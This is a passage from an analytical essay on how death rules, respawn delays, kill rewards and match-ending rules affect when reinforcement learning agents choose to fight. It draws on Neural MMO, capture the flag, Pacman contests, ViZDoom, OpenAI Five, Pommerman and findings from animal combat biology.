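The reported behaviour fits this difference. Elimination agents first learned to aim, then fought mostly one against one. After about 160 million steps, they charged into enemy territory as a group. Capture-the-flag agents also began by shooting at each other, and they were still ignoring the flag at 14 million steps. By 80 million steps, they guarded their base and chased opponents who had taken their flag. Some waited in the enemy base and pelted the flag carrier when it returned, which was when it had most to lose from being hit.

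The death rule may not be the only cause, because the rewards differ too. A hit is worth between a tenth and a twentieth of a win in Elimination, but a hundredth in capture the flag. Berges also describes what the agents did in training videos without counting how often. A cleaner test would keep the flag and the rewards the same and change only what happens after a hit.

The training method also affects C. It rewards the group as a whole, and Berges explains that agents can learn to act for the team's benefit at their own expense. An agent eliminated early still shares in the reward for a later win, so it loses less by being eliminated than would an agent that had to survive to be rewarded.

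### Food that counts only at home

In a Pacman version of capture the flag, based on course projects from UC Berkeley, C grows during a raid. Each team has half the board. An agent is a ghost in its own half and becomes a Pacman when it crosses into the other. There it eats the opponents' food, but their ghosts can eat it.

The University of Maryland's *Contest* from 2013 gives a team a point as soon as its Pacman eats a dot. A Pacman that gets eaten returns to its starting position, so it loses only its place on the board. In Virginia Tech's *Contest* from 2015 and UT Austin's from 2024, dots score only when the Pacman carries them back to its own side. If a ghost eats the Pacman first, the dots return to the board.

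Under the newer rule, a Pacman has to decide when to turn back. Suppose it carries k dots, and going for one more adds a risk r of being eaten. One more dot is worthwhile if

(1 − r)(k + 1) > k

which means that k must be below (1 − r)/r. With a 10 per cent risk, the Pacman should go for another dot while it carries eight or fewer, and at nine it breaks even. Under the older rule, the dots it had already eaten were safe, and it risked only its position. The newer rule also gives defenders a reason to prefer a loaded Pacman to an empty one, although neither version awards points for the kill itself.

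Dying can even help a player in this game. When a Pacman eats a power capsule, the opposing ghosts become "scared" for 40 moves, during which a Pacman can eat them. An eaten ghost returns to its starting position and is no longer scared. If that position is close to the food under attack, the ghost may defend better after dying, so C is negative.

### Spawn killing

When players return to a predictable place, opponents know where to wait for them. Attacking players as they enter or re-enter a game is called spawn killing. The attacker can aim in advance while the victim is still getting its bearings, so its probability p of winning the fight is high. Jaderberg and colleagues' agents learned to camp in the enemy base, although they were waiting for the flag to reappear, not for players to return.

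Spawn killing can turn a short delay into a long one. If the delay is T steps and an attacker kills each returning player again with probability q before it gets away, the average time out of play is about

T / (1 − q)

With a 20-step delay and q = 0.8, a player is out for 100 steps, so C and B are both five times as large as the 20-step delay alone would make them.

In Neural MMO, dead agents do not return, but new ones keep arriving at random points along the edges of the map. An attacker waiting there could keep killing them as they appeared. In the 2019 version, one close-range hit could kill a healthy agent, and the attacker took a unit of food and a unit of water for each point of damage. Suarez and colleagues therefore made agents immune for their first 15 ticks. They explain that human games often have similar protection because spawn killing makes play uninteresting.

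Agents move at most one tile per tick, so a newcomer can get up to 15 tiles away before it becomes vulnerable. An attacker can follow at the same speed and strike on the sixteenth tick, but this is rarely a good way to feed itself. If it finds nothing to eat or drink on the way, it uses up 15 units of food and 15 of water, and the kill returns only 10 of each. The immunity thus works partly by raising F. It could also let a newcomer attack others while they can't hurt it, but a designer can prevent this by ending the protection when the player first attacks.

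Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Neural MMO v1.3*, kept a ban on attacking recent arrivals for the map they used in their experiments. For a new, larger map they designed a different system:

- Agents are completely safe in a small area around the point of entry, which has little or no food.
- Outside it, only agents within a fixed distance of their own level can attack them. An agent's level reflects its combat skills.
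- Farther from the entry area there is more food, but increasingly powerful agents can attack.

Agents can stay in the safe area as long as they like, but the lack of food, rather than a timer, pushes them to leave. An agent starts with 10 units each of food and water, uses one of each per tick, and begins to lose health when either runs out, after about ten ticks. If the area had plenty of food, agents that earn reward for survival would have little reason to leave.

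Level ranges rule out fights in which a veteran is almost certain to beat a newcomer, but an agent of similar level can still wait for newcomers just outside the safe area. Because agents gain levels by fighting, one that keeps attacking newcomers should eventually reach too high a level to be allowed to attack them. Suarez and colleagues did not use this map in their experiments, so whether trained agents would wait there is untested.

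## One life: permanent death and the value of the future

A player that respawns loses time, its position and perhaps a flag, while one that dies permanently loses all the reward it would have gone on to earn.

### What a dead agent would have earned

When a reinforcement learner dies, its rewards stop, and training credits its earlier actions only with the rewards it received before death. The learner has no built-in concept of death beyond this, so its loss from dying, C, is the discounted reward it would have received if it had lived.

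In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, agents' only reward was 1 point for every tick they stayed alive. Suarez and colleagues also trained a value function, which predicts an agent's future discounted reward from what it can see. Here that prediction is a discounted estimate of the time until death, so it estimates C, the future reward an agent loses by dying. At the discount factor they used, γ = 0.99, this loss can't exceed 100 points. An agent with 50 ticks left to live would lose 39.5 points by dying now, and one with 130 ticks left would lose 72.9.

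A dangerous world lowers C as well. If an agent has a fixed probability h of dying on each tick, its remaining life is worth

1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

That comes to about 50 points when h is 1 per cent, 17 at 5 per cent and 9 at 10 per cent. Agents whose opponents kill more often have less to lose in any one fight, even though the death rule is the same.

C also changes during a life. The 2019 agents started with 10 health and lost 1 per tick without food and another 1 without water. An agent at full health that has water but has run out of food and can't find more has ten ticks left, which are worth 9.6 points.

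### Rewarding survival or penalising death

In later versions of Neural MMO, the default reward was 0 on every tick and −1 at death. This may look like a harsher rule than 1 point per tick, but with discounting the two are equivalent. For an agent that dies after T more ticks, the totals are

+1 per tick alive: (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

−1 at death: −γ^T

Adding 1 to the second total and dividing by 1 − γ gives the first. A longer life scores higher under both, because a later penalty is discounted more.

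| Ticks until death | +1 per tick alive | −1 at death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 50 | 39.5 | −0.61 |
| 130 | 72.9 | −0.27 |
| 500 | 99.3 | −0.01 |

The two rewards also lead to the same choices about risk. Under either one, an agent should prefer surviving 60 ticks for certain to a coin toss between surviving 200 ticks and dying immediately.

Without discounting, the equivalence no longer holds. Every death lowers the return by exactly 1 whenever it happens, so an agent that will die eventually has no reason to delay it. Suarez and colleagues report that their 2019 agents could perform well without discounting, although training was less stable. This was possible because those agents earned a point for each tick.

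The discount factor also has to be the same for both. When Suarez and colleagues adopted the −1 reward in the 2020 version, they used γ = 0.95, which limits C to the equivalent of 20 ticks. An agent with 50 ticks ahead of it would lose 92 per cent of that maximum by dying. The lower discount factor made the agents more short-sighted, which the change of reward alone would not have done.

Time limits cause a subtler problem. Suppose an episode stops in 10 ticks and the learner treats the stop as the end of its rewards. At 1 point per tick, an agent that dies now loses 9.6 points. Under the other reward, it loses the full 1 point, as much as an agent that could otherwise live forever.

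The two rewards can then favour opposite choices. For example, an agent might have to choose between living exactly five more ticks and taking a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of immediate death and a 40 per cent chance of reaching the time limit. The safe option is better if the agent earns 1 point per tick, at 4.9 points against 3.8, but the gamble is better if the only reward is −1 at death, at −0.6 against −0.95. This is because an agent that reaches the time limit avoids the penalty.

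The usual remedy is bootstrapping, in which the learner adds an estimate of the rewards it would have received after the cut-off. The 2020 version of Neural MMO did not need this, because the world never reset during training and each training sequence covered one agent's whole life. In 2021, Suarez and colleagues trained agents on small maps with a horizon of 1,024 steps. They divided play into 256-step fragments and used bootstrapping to join them. A learner must also bootstrap at the final step to keep the two survival rewards equivalent.

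A game can reward survival by giving an agent 1 point per tick alive or −1 at death, but any other reward will have a different value relative to survival under each scheme. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 for finding an item is worth a tenth of a tick of life under the first scheme and ten ticks under the second. A designer who switches from the first to the second should therefore multiply all the other rewards by 1 − γ, in this case 0.01.

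### When animals fight to the death

Biologists have studied a similar trade-off in animals. Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, analysed a "sequential assessment game" in which a fight ends when one contestant gives up or dies. The contestants are unsure at first which of them is stronger. As the fight goes on, each gets a better idea of its chances and can decide whether to stay. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, compare this learning to estimating an average from repeated, imperfect measurements.

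Enquist and Leimar found that the outcome depends heavily on the balance between the value of the contested resource and the value of the future. A simplified version shows why. Let V be the value of the prize and W the value of the future an animal keeps if it withdraws. If it fights to the end, it wins with probability p and has both V and W. Otherwise it dies and has neither. Fighting is better than withdrawing when p(V + W) > W, or

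p > W / (V + W)

This is the first section's condition for attacking, with no reward forgone while fighting (F = 0), W in place of C, and V in place of B + L, the removal benefit plus the direct gain. An animal needs a 90 per cent chance of winning if its future is worth nine times the prize, but only a 10 per cent chance if the prize is worth nine times its future. An animal with no future outside the contest should fight at any odds, even if it is the weaker contestant.

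This theory changed how biologists explain why animals hold back in fights. Maynard Smith and Price, who introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973, argued that the reason was the threat of retaliation. Leimar and McNamara conclude that the animal's remaining chances to reproduce matter more.

At most one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit a colony, and the queens fight to the death even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over the webs of females, which are hard to find. Researchers fitted a version of the assessment game to these fights, and it matched the data on whether they ended in lethal injury or retreat. The spider result is the most direct test of the model, since fig wasp species may differ in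 other ways that affect how they fight.

*Effect of variation in objective resource value on extreme male combat*, a study of the parasitic wasp *Anastatus disparis*, explains why deadly fights occur mainly among insects and arachnids. In many of these species, females mate only once or a few times and have a short reproductive life, so a male that gives up one mating opportunity can't expect many others.

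The value of an animal's future also depends on how often the others fight. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, argue that a model should not treat the prize and the cost of fighting as constants. In their model, animals without a territory inspect occupied ones at a rate v and sometimes challenge the owner. If owners fight with probability x, intruders fight with probability y, and the loser of a fight dies with probability d, an intruder's death rate is

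μ + xyvd/2

where μ is its death rate from other causes. The 2 is there because each side wins half the fights. With μ = 0.1, v = 1 and d = 0.2, an intruder lives for 10 units of time on average if nobody fights and only 5 if everybody does.

Animals with shorter lives lose less by dying in a fight, so they have more reason to fight. But deaths also free up territories, so an intruder may do better to wait for a vacancy. Kokko and colleagues found that universal fighting is stable when intruders die quickly from other causes, owners live long, and intruders rarely come across new territories. They call intruders in this position "desperadoes". Universal fighting is also more likely to be stable when fights are less deadly.

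Under permanent death, an agent trained to survive should be cautious when it is doing well and reckless when it is about to die anyway. If a Neural MMO agent is starving with 9.6 points of life left, and winning a fight would let it steal enough food to raise that to 40, it should attack when its chance of winning is above 24 per cent. A well-fed agent that could only go from 40 points to 45 would need a chance above 89 per cent.

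### Many players and a fixed food supply

In a group, other survivors share what the killer gains. If N equal players share a fixed flow of food and an absence lasts equally long for both sides, B is C/(N − 1), as the first section showed. With no direct gain and no reward forgone while fighting, attacking a peaceful player pays only if

p > C / (B + C) = (N − 1) / N

| Players sharing the food | Chance of winning an attacker needs |
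|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.938 |
| 128 | 0.992 |

The length of an eliminated player's absence cancels out, so making elimination permanent changes these figures only if fighting has a drawback that doesn't depend on that length, such as time spent aiming.

With 128 players, the killer gains only 1/127 of what the victim loses, so everyone would rather let someone else do the killing.

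If nobody replaces dead players, the minimum win probability that justifies an attack falls with each death. It is 0.75 with four players, 0.67 with three and 0.5 with two. A player that wins 70 per cent of its fights should therefore wait for the first death before attacking. Permanent death can thus lead to few fights early in the game and more later, even if the last survivor gets no bonus.

Fear, the other motive for attacking, does not weaken when there are many players. With 128 players, C = 40 and p = 0.6, striking first at a rival that is certain to attack is better than waiting by (2p − 1)(B + C), or about 8 points on average. Attacking a peaceful player at the same odds loses nearly 16 points on average.

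Agents can also respond to the threat of attack by keeping their distance. In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, Suarez and colleagues made close-range attacks deadly so that whoever struck first would win and agents would have reason to avoid one another. The researchers placed a second agent at each position around the first and recorded how the value function changed. Within a few minutes of training, the resulting maps showed a bull's-eye pattern of avoidance. Agents also compete for food, so the threat of attack may not be the only reason for the pattern.

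### When a newcomer replaces the dead

A population can keep its size even when each agent's death is permanent, as long as new agents replace the dead. In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, one new agent entered each world on every tick until the world reached its cap, which was between 16 and 128 in the main experiments. Those experiments compared population sizes under this rule and found that agents trained in larger populations foraged better. They didn't test the effect of the rule itself.

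A victim still lost everything it had left (C), but the killer's benefit (B) was small and brief. In a full world, a new agent arrived on the next tick, so the number of agents needing food hardly changed.

The killer could still have some extra food nearby for a while, because newcomers started at the edge of the map. On an 80-by-80 map, an agent that moves one tile per tick needs about 40 ticks to reach the centre. To include this difference, let D_B be the discounted time for which the killer has less competition, and D_C the discounted time the victim would have lived. The bar for attacking becomes

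p > (N − 1) / (N − 1 + D_B/D_C)

Suppose four agents share a patch and the victim would have lived for another 130 ticks. If no agent ever replaced the victim and the killer also expected to live another 130 ticks, the bar would be 0.75. It would be 0.87 if a newcomer took 40 ticks to arrive, and 0.995 if the newcomer appeared in the patch on the next tick.

Refill has this effect only when the world is full. With one arrival per tick, the average number of agents alive settles at about the average lifetime in ticks, so a world with a cap of 128 stays full only if agents live for at least 128 ticks on average. If they live for 50, about 50 are alive at a time, and a new one arrives every tick whether or not anyone has just died. A kill then doesn't bring a replacement any sooner, and the world has one fewer agent until the victim would have died anyway.

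A cap of 16 was much easier to reach. Agents in the 2019 version started with 32 units each of food and water and used one of each per tick, so even an agent that never ate or drank could last about 37 ticks if nobody attacked it.

An agent's death also didn't end the neural network that controlled it. In the 2019 experiments, groups of up to 16 agents shared one set of weights, and new agents used those weights too. Training on one agent's death could therefore change how new agents behaved, even though the dead agent received no more rewards.

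### Neural MMO agents with and without combat

The 2021 version gives the clearest figures on how fighting affected lifetimes in Neural MMO. Suarez and colleagues tested hand-written programs and neural networks trained only to survive. The foraging agents could not attack. In each test, an agent's opponents were copies of itself.

| Agent | Average lifetime, small maps (ticks) | Kills per agent, small maps | Average lifetime, large maps (ticks) | Kills per agent, large maps |
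|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, foraging only | 132.14 | 0.00 | 356.13 | 0.00 |
| Trained, with combat | 51.86 | 1.00 | 57.12 | 0.96 |
| Hand-written, foraging only | 252.38 | 0.00 | 3,224.31 | 0.00 |
| Hand-written, with combat | 76.52 | 0.69 | 426.44 | 0.71 |

On small maps, the trained agents with combat lived less than half as long as the foragers. An agent can die only once, so an average of 1.00 kills per agent implies that other agents caused almost every death. (The count can't be exact, since agents trained on large maps and tested on small ones averaged 1.01.)

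Lifetimes also changed during training, rising while agents learned to find food and then falling as they learned to fight. Suarez and colleagues explain that lifetimes fell because the agents' opponents had also become more capable. Later in training, the agents learned to attack computer-controlled characters that did not fight back, which gave them combat experience and armour. The only reward throughout was the penalty for dying.

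The hand-written programs support this explanation. The combat program gathered food in the same way as the foraging program and could also fight or flee, yet it lived only 76.52 ticks instead of 252.38 when it had to survive among attackers.

Death was permanent for every agent in the table, so the comparisons show the effect of letting agents attack, not the effect of permanent death. Agents also gained stolen food and higher skill levels from combat, so the number of kills doesn't measure how much they gained from having fewer competitors. With a large population, that gain should have been small.

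A direct test would compare permanent death with a rule that brings the dead agent back as the newcomer. Under both rules, a new agent would appear at the edge of the map after each death. The only difference would be whether training adds the rewards of the new life to those of the old one. If it does, C is roughly the value of the current life minus the value of a new one.

Suppose a new life is worth 40 points. An agent whose current life is worth 73 would lose 33 points by dying, rather than the 73 it would lose under permanent death. A starving agent whose life is worth 10 would gain 30, since it would return with a fresh supply of food and water. Memory and skill levels would have to reset under both rules. Such a test would change C while initially leaving B the same, which the Gathering experiment on respawn delays could not do. B could still come to differ between the two groups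 of agents as they learned different behaviour.

More recent versions of the platform give agents other goals. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) scores users by the number of tasks their agents complete, and each user controls 8 of the 128 agents. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that each agent in the competition received a task at the start of an episode on a new map. If the reward counts only a single task, C is the chance that the agent would still complete it if it stayed alive, multiplied by the task's value. C drops to zero once the agent completes the task, so dying after that doesn't reduce its reward.

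### Credit for what happens after death

An agent may help its team most by dying, but if its rewards stop at death, it can't learn that its sacrifice led to a later success. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) call this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

In the game Dungeon Escape, one agent must sacrifice itself for its team. Five agents have to leave through a locked door, and a green dragon holds the key. To get it, one agent must run into the dragon, which removes both from the game. The whole team earns 1 point if at least one agent then gets out. Meanwhile, two pink dragons hunt the agents, and the team fails if the green dragon reaches a portal.

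Cohen and colleagues first trained each agent independently with PPO, a standard algorithm. The agents learned to use the key if they saw it, but not to attack the dragon that held it. They escaped about half the time, when one of them happened to bump into the dragon. Their scores then fell during training, which suggests they were learning to avoid the dragon.

This makes sense from a single agent's point of view. If the team escapes half the time through someone else's accident, staying alive is worth about 0.5 to the agent and dying is worth nothing. C is therefore 0.5. For the team, the cost of an agent's death is

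C = (team's expected reward if the agent lives) − (team's expected reward if it dies)

If the four survivors would escape 90 per cent of the time once they had the key, this is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the team gains from the death that each agent is learning to avoid.

One way to credit a dead agent for its team's later rewards is to keep it in the training data, in an absorbing state, until the episode ends for the whole group. In this state, the agent receives a fixed placeholder instead of a real observation, and its actions have no effect. The learner can then trace the later rewards back to what the agent did before it died.

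Cohen and colleagues generally advise against using placeholders for dead agents. The computer has to store and process data for agents that no longer act, and if more than half the group has died, the dead take up more storage and processing than the living. The same placeholder can also come before either a win or a loss, which makes its value hard to estimate.

Using placeholders for missing inputs can also make learning harder. In one simple task, a network had to calculate the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a placeholder of 0 for each missing number. It learned more slowly when more of the numbers could be missing. When the placeholder was 0.4, it could not solve the task, because 0.4 could also be a real number. A network using attention, a mechanism that can process any number of inputs, received only the real numbers and learned much faster.

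Cohen and colleagues used attention in their method, MA-POCA (Multi-Agent POsthumous Credit Assignment). During training, a separate network called a critic estimates the team's future reward from the observations of the agents that are still alive. If an agent dies on one step, the learning target for that step still includes the critic's estimate for the survivors on later steps. The method also compares the result with the team's expected result, averaged over the agent's possible actions. An agent that runs into the green dragon therefore gets credit for improving its team's chances, even though it dies before the door opens.

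In Dungeon Escape, MA-POCA learned much faster than a version of COMA, an earlier team-learning method, that used absorbing states as placeholders. The placeholders slowed learning but didn't stop COMA from eventually finding the best policy. The results were similar in Baton Pass, where an agent collects food and presses a button to create the next agent. In two games without births or deaths, MA-POCA had only a small advantage. Cohen and colleagues designed Dungeon Escape and Baton Pass themselves, and neither game has a rival team, so it is less clear how much MA-POCA helps when opponents kill agents.

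*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* describes a recent environment that still uses a form of absorbing state. Its players gather materials and make tools in a Minecraft-like world until all of them are dead. Dead players become invisible to the others, their health stops changing, and the environment replaces their actions with an empty action. Each player's observation includes whether it is alive, so a network can learn that a dead player will earn no more achievements.

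In the standard setting, each player earns 1 point for every new achievement, plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses. A player that dies from the full 9 health loses only 0.9 points directly, less than it earns for a single achievement. For a player that has just started, most of C is the achievements it will never reach, so C is much smaller for a player that has already completed most of the 22 available.

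The paper raises the concern that agents which survive longer get more useful practice, which may widen their lead over those that die early. This did not happen over 100 million training steps. The researchers fixed the length of each episode when comparing one player with several, because a group would otherwise keep playing as long as any member survived, and so play for longer than a lone player.

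## Points for kills, penalties for deaths and the rule that ends the match

A player who dies already loses future reward, but many designers add a penalty for death, and many also reward kills. The effect of these penalties and rewards depends on how much other reward is still to come, and therefore on when the match ends.

### Fanti's three levels of competitiveness

In Fanti's survival environment, two agents share a walled room containing items that restore health. Each has a short-range weapon. The safe zone shrinks to nothing in every variant, so both agents eventually die even if they never fight. Fanti trained each variant for 10 million steps, using three sets of rules:

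| | Low competitiveness | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step alive | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Each step dead | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Each kill | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Dying | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Match ends when | All are dead | One is left | One is left |

Kills were most frequent under the low setting, although the labels suggest that fighting should increase from left to right. Even there, kills averaged less than one per match. Agents in that setting did not seek each other out, but they almost always attacked an opponent that came within range.

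Under the medium setting, kills nearly disappeared during training. The agents kept swinging their weapons when nobody was near and almost stopped when an opponent came into range. In a second medium variant, which added breakable boxes, they attacked only when a box was in range. Under the high setting, which also had boxes, kills rose slowly but stayed close to zero.

### Why a kill can cost the killer

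With two agents, the medium rules end the match as soon as one dies, so the winner stops earning its point per step and the penalty for being dead hardly matters. Fanti notes that the agents' total rewards differ by only 1 point.

Suppose both agents could survive for another 200 steps. At Fanti's discount factor of γ = 0.99, those steps are worth 86.6 points. An agent that dies now loses those points, so C is about 87. Its killer loses them too, so B is about −87, and even an attack that is certain to succeed leaves the attacker worse off.

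The medium rules also remove fear as a motive for attacking. The advantage of striking first at a hostile rival is (2p − 1)(B + C), and under these rules B and C cancel out. An agent under attack can gain by running away, but it gains almost nothing by killing its attacker, since the match ends whichever of them dies.

Under the low rules, the match continues after a kill and the killer keeps earning points. C is still 87, while B is zero or slightly positive because the survivor has the healing items to itself. Attacking a peaceful opponent is therefore not worth any serious risk, but attacking a hostile one first is worth about 17 points if p is 0.6. Since both agents used the same neural network, an agent that had learned to attack at close range always faced an opponent that had learned the same. This may be why they fought when they met, even though Fanti saw no clear incentive for it.

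### Waiting for the end of the match

Under the high rules, an agent can earn 100 points at once by killing its opponent, but it then gives up the rest of its survival reward. Suppose it has T steps left before the disappearing safe zone kills it. If it waits peacefully, it collects 1 point per step and then pays the death penalty:

(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ) − 100γ^T

At γ = 0.99 this equals 100 − 200γ^T. If it attacks now, it gains 100 with probability p and loses 100 otherwise, an average of 200p − 100. Attacking is better than waiting when

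p > 1 − γ^T

| Steps left | Value of waiting | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98.7 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 73.2 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 26.8 | 0.63 |
| 69 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −63.6 | 0.18 |

Two evenly matched agents should therefore avoid attacking each other until about 69 steps before the end. An agent that knew the other would not attack would score even higher by collecting survival points for as long as possible and attacking at the last moment.

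Fanti explains the lack of fighting in much the same way. Because matches under the medium and high rules end with one survivor, an agent that avoids early fights may earn far more from staying alive than from a kill. Fanti suggests either removing the kill reward and relying on indirect competition, or increasing the reward. If a kill were worth 500 points and death still cost 100, the bar with 200 steps left would fall from 0.87 to 0.29.

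The trained agents did not follow this calculation closely. Some matches under the high rules ended with an early kill and poor scores. In others, the agents ignored each other until the safe zone forced them out, and both scored well. In still others, agents died because they strayed outside the zone. Fear of being attacked could explain some of the early kills, since striking first at an opponent who is sure to attack is worth 200(2p − 1), or 40 points at p = 0.6. But these agents also collected fewer healing items than those in the other variants, so they may not have learned the game well.

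Fanti expects that the peaceful agents might start to fight over the safe zone if they trained more on the final phases. Under the medium rules this seems unlikely with only two agents, because when one dies, the match ends for the winner too. Until the last step or two, an agent does better if both stay alive.

A fixed end can also make agents reckless, because a unit that dies on the last turn loses no future turns. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a turn-based combat simulation where a 25-point bonus at the end of the game discouraged units from moving into enemy range on the final turn. The reward formula also accounts for how much of the force survives.

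### Two against two

Fanti also trained teams of two under the same three sets of rules. Teammates shared all their rewards and could not hurt each other. Under the low and medium rules, rewards rose for about 4 million steps and then fell. By 10 million steps, the agents had spread out towards the corners of the room, and one member of each team often died early outside the safe zone. The agents still attacked almost any opponent within range.

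Fanti thought it more likely that the agents had learned to avoid one another than that they had forgotten what they had learned. An attack does much more damage than being outside the safe zone, so an agent near others may be in more danger than one outside the zone. The shared reward also made agents careless. The team keeps earning its point per step as long as one teammate survives, so the first death reduces the team's reward very little.

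The termination rule is another possible reason these agents did not learn to hold their fire. With two players on each side, the first kill doesn't end the match, so the killer's team keeps earning rewards. Only the kill that eliminates a team's last player ends the match and stops those rewards. Even so, kills stayed below one per match in every team variant.

These experiments were part of a master's thesis, and Fanti acknowledges that training was much shorter than in related work. The agents also struggled to control their movement and sometimes overshot items or drifted out of the zone. The comparison between the low and medium rules is the most informative because two of those variants had the same items and reward for staying alive. The comparison would be stronger with three or more separate players, since the first kill would not end the match.

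### When opponents are worth points

In a deathmatch, players earn points by killing one another, and the dead return to play. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes two contests for programs that play the shooter Doom using only the image on the screen. The score was kills minus suicides, which were common because players could blow themselves up with their own rockets. Players lost no points when someone else killed them. In 2016, a dead player returned immediately, as far from the others as possible, and nobody could hurt it for two seconds.

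The winner of the 2016 contest on a known map depended on the scoring rule. The last column below shows what the top three would have scored if every death had cost a point.

| Bot | Kills | Suicides | All deaths | Official score | Kills minus all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 597 | 38 | 413 | 559 | 184 |
| Arnold | 532 | 119 | 217 | 413 | 315 |
| Clyde | 476 | 83 | 509 | 393 | −33 |

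Arnold would have beaten F1 if bots had lost more than about 0.53 points each time an opponent killed them. Arnold's designers had programmed it to crouch all the time, and many shots missed it because no bot could aim up or down. Its lower number of deaths therefore doesn't show that it was more cautious.

For 2017 the organisers banned crouching and made dead players wait ten seconds before returning. They wanted to encourage survival over "reckless killing" and to limit how many points strong bots could take from weak ones. In Gathering, a longer delay helps the survivor, who gets the absent player's apples. In a deathmatch, players score by killing opponents and can't kill one who is waiting to return, so a longer delay raises C but makes B negative.

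Waiting to respawn took a lot of scoring time from a good player. Marvin, which won on the known map in 2017, scored 248 points in 100 minutes of play and died 213 times. It spent about 35 of those minutes waiting, so it scored about 3.8 points per minute alive and could have scored about 0.64 more points in the time taken by each ten-second wait. It also died less than any other bot, because it spent much of its time collecting armour and medical kits.

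There is no clear sign that the bots as a group became more careful. On the known-map track, each bot died about 46 times per ten-minute match in 2016 and about 28 times in 2017. But if each death in 2017 kept a bot out of play for ten seconds, bots died about 5.3 times per minute alive that year, compared with 4.6 in 2016. Wydmuch and colleagues found the 2017 bots much stronger, so better opponents may have hidden an increase in caution.

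A score based on the ratio of kills to deaths can reward a player for hiding and taking only safe shots. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), which covers the work on Arnold, uses this ratio but also reports the number of kills because of such "camper" behaviour. On the unfamiliar maps in 2016, Arnold's score was 32.8 times its number of deaths, but it finished well behind IntelAct, with 164 points to 256.

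### Why OpenAI Five lost points for killing

A kill may already bring so much reward that the designer wants to reduce it. OpenAI Five was a system that learned Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists its rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the match | +5 to every hero on the team |
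| The hero dies | −1 |
| The hero kills an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Gaining gold | +0.006 per unit |
| Gaining experience | +0.002 per point |

The reward for the kill itself is negative because killing a hero also brings gold and experience, which the agent is rewarded for separately. The developers thought those rewards were too high and used the deduction to reduce the total. For example, a kill that brought 300 gold and 300 experience would earn 2.4 points from those two rewards and 1.8 after the deduction, so the total would still be positive.

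The system also subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so a death that takes 1 point from the victim gives each of its five opponents 0.2. It multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their reward late in the match. The penalty for a death therefore falls from a fifth of the reward for winning at the start of the match to about a twenty-third after 30 minutes.

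A setting called team spirit determines how much of each hero's reward its teammates share. When a hero dies, it bears the whole penalty if team spirit is zero, while each of the team's five heroes loses 0.2 if it is one. The developers started with a low value so that heroes could learn to fight individually, but ultimately wanted a value of one, which makes each hero act for the team.

In a smaller experiment, the developers removed all the rewards except those for winning and losing. Training took much longer, but the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It played worse early in matches but coordinated its fights near the end.

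### How agents learn to avoid attacking

Pommerman, a research version of the game Bomberman, places four agents in the corners of a small board. An agent can attack only by laying a bomb, which explodes ten steps later and kills any agent in the blast, including the one that laid it. In the free-for-all version, the last agent alive wins.

*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) reports that learning agents often settle on never laying a bomb. To explain why, *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) calculates how often an agent kills itself if it lays a bomb and then moves at random, as agents do early in training. The chance is about 40 per cent on a typical starting board and 16 per cent on an empty one. In one narrow corridor, only one of nearly two million possible sequences of moves is safe.

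An agent may need to lay eight bombs to clear a path to its opponents. If each bomb has a 40 per cent chance of killing the agent, it would survive all eight in fewer than 2 per cent of attempts. Even if it survives, it gets no reward until all its opponents are dead.

With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a simple calculation shows how high the bar is. Suppose a match will end in a draw unless the agent lays a bomb, and the bomb kills the agent with probability x. If the agent survives, it wins with probability w and otherwise draws. Laying the bomb is better than doing nothing when

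(1 − x)w > x

At x = 0.4, w must be above two-thirds. A skilled agent that never blows itself up would lose nothing by laying bombs, but an agent that stops laying them can't become skilled. It may also win without attacking, because its opponents often kill themselves.

*Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019) describes an agent that learned to hide in a corner and wait for the others to eliminate themselves, though the test covered only about five matches. Agents can also learn safer ways to attack. In *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018), they learned to kick opponents' bombs more readily than their own.

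To keep the agent from becoming passive, Gao and colleagues blocked moves that were certain to kill it. Without this filter, an agent using the PPO algorithm never won in 5,000 rounds of training with 80 matches each, even though its opponents stood still. With the filter, it learned to win. The death penalty was the same in both cases, so it made agents passive only in combination with the high risk of dying while they were still learning.

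Rewarding agents for each enemy death doesn't necessarily teach them to kill. In *Skynet*, Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) trained a two-agent team that gained 0.5 points when an opponent died and lost 0.5 when a teammate did. The game does not identify who laid a bomb, so agents received the same reward whether they killed an opponent or it killed itself. The researchers therefore trained them against opponents that moved safely and never laid bombs. Waiting for these opponents to die led only to draws, which earned no reward. The team won fewer than 20 per cent of these matches, compared with about 70 per cent against opponents that did not move, but it later came second among learning agents in a 2018 competition.

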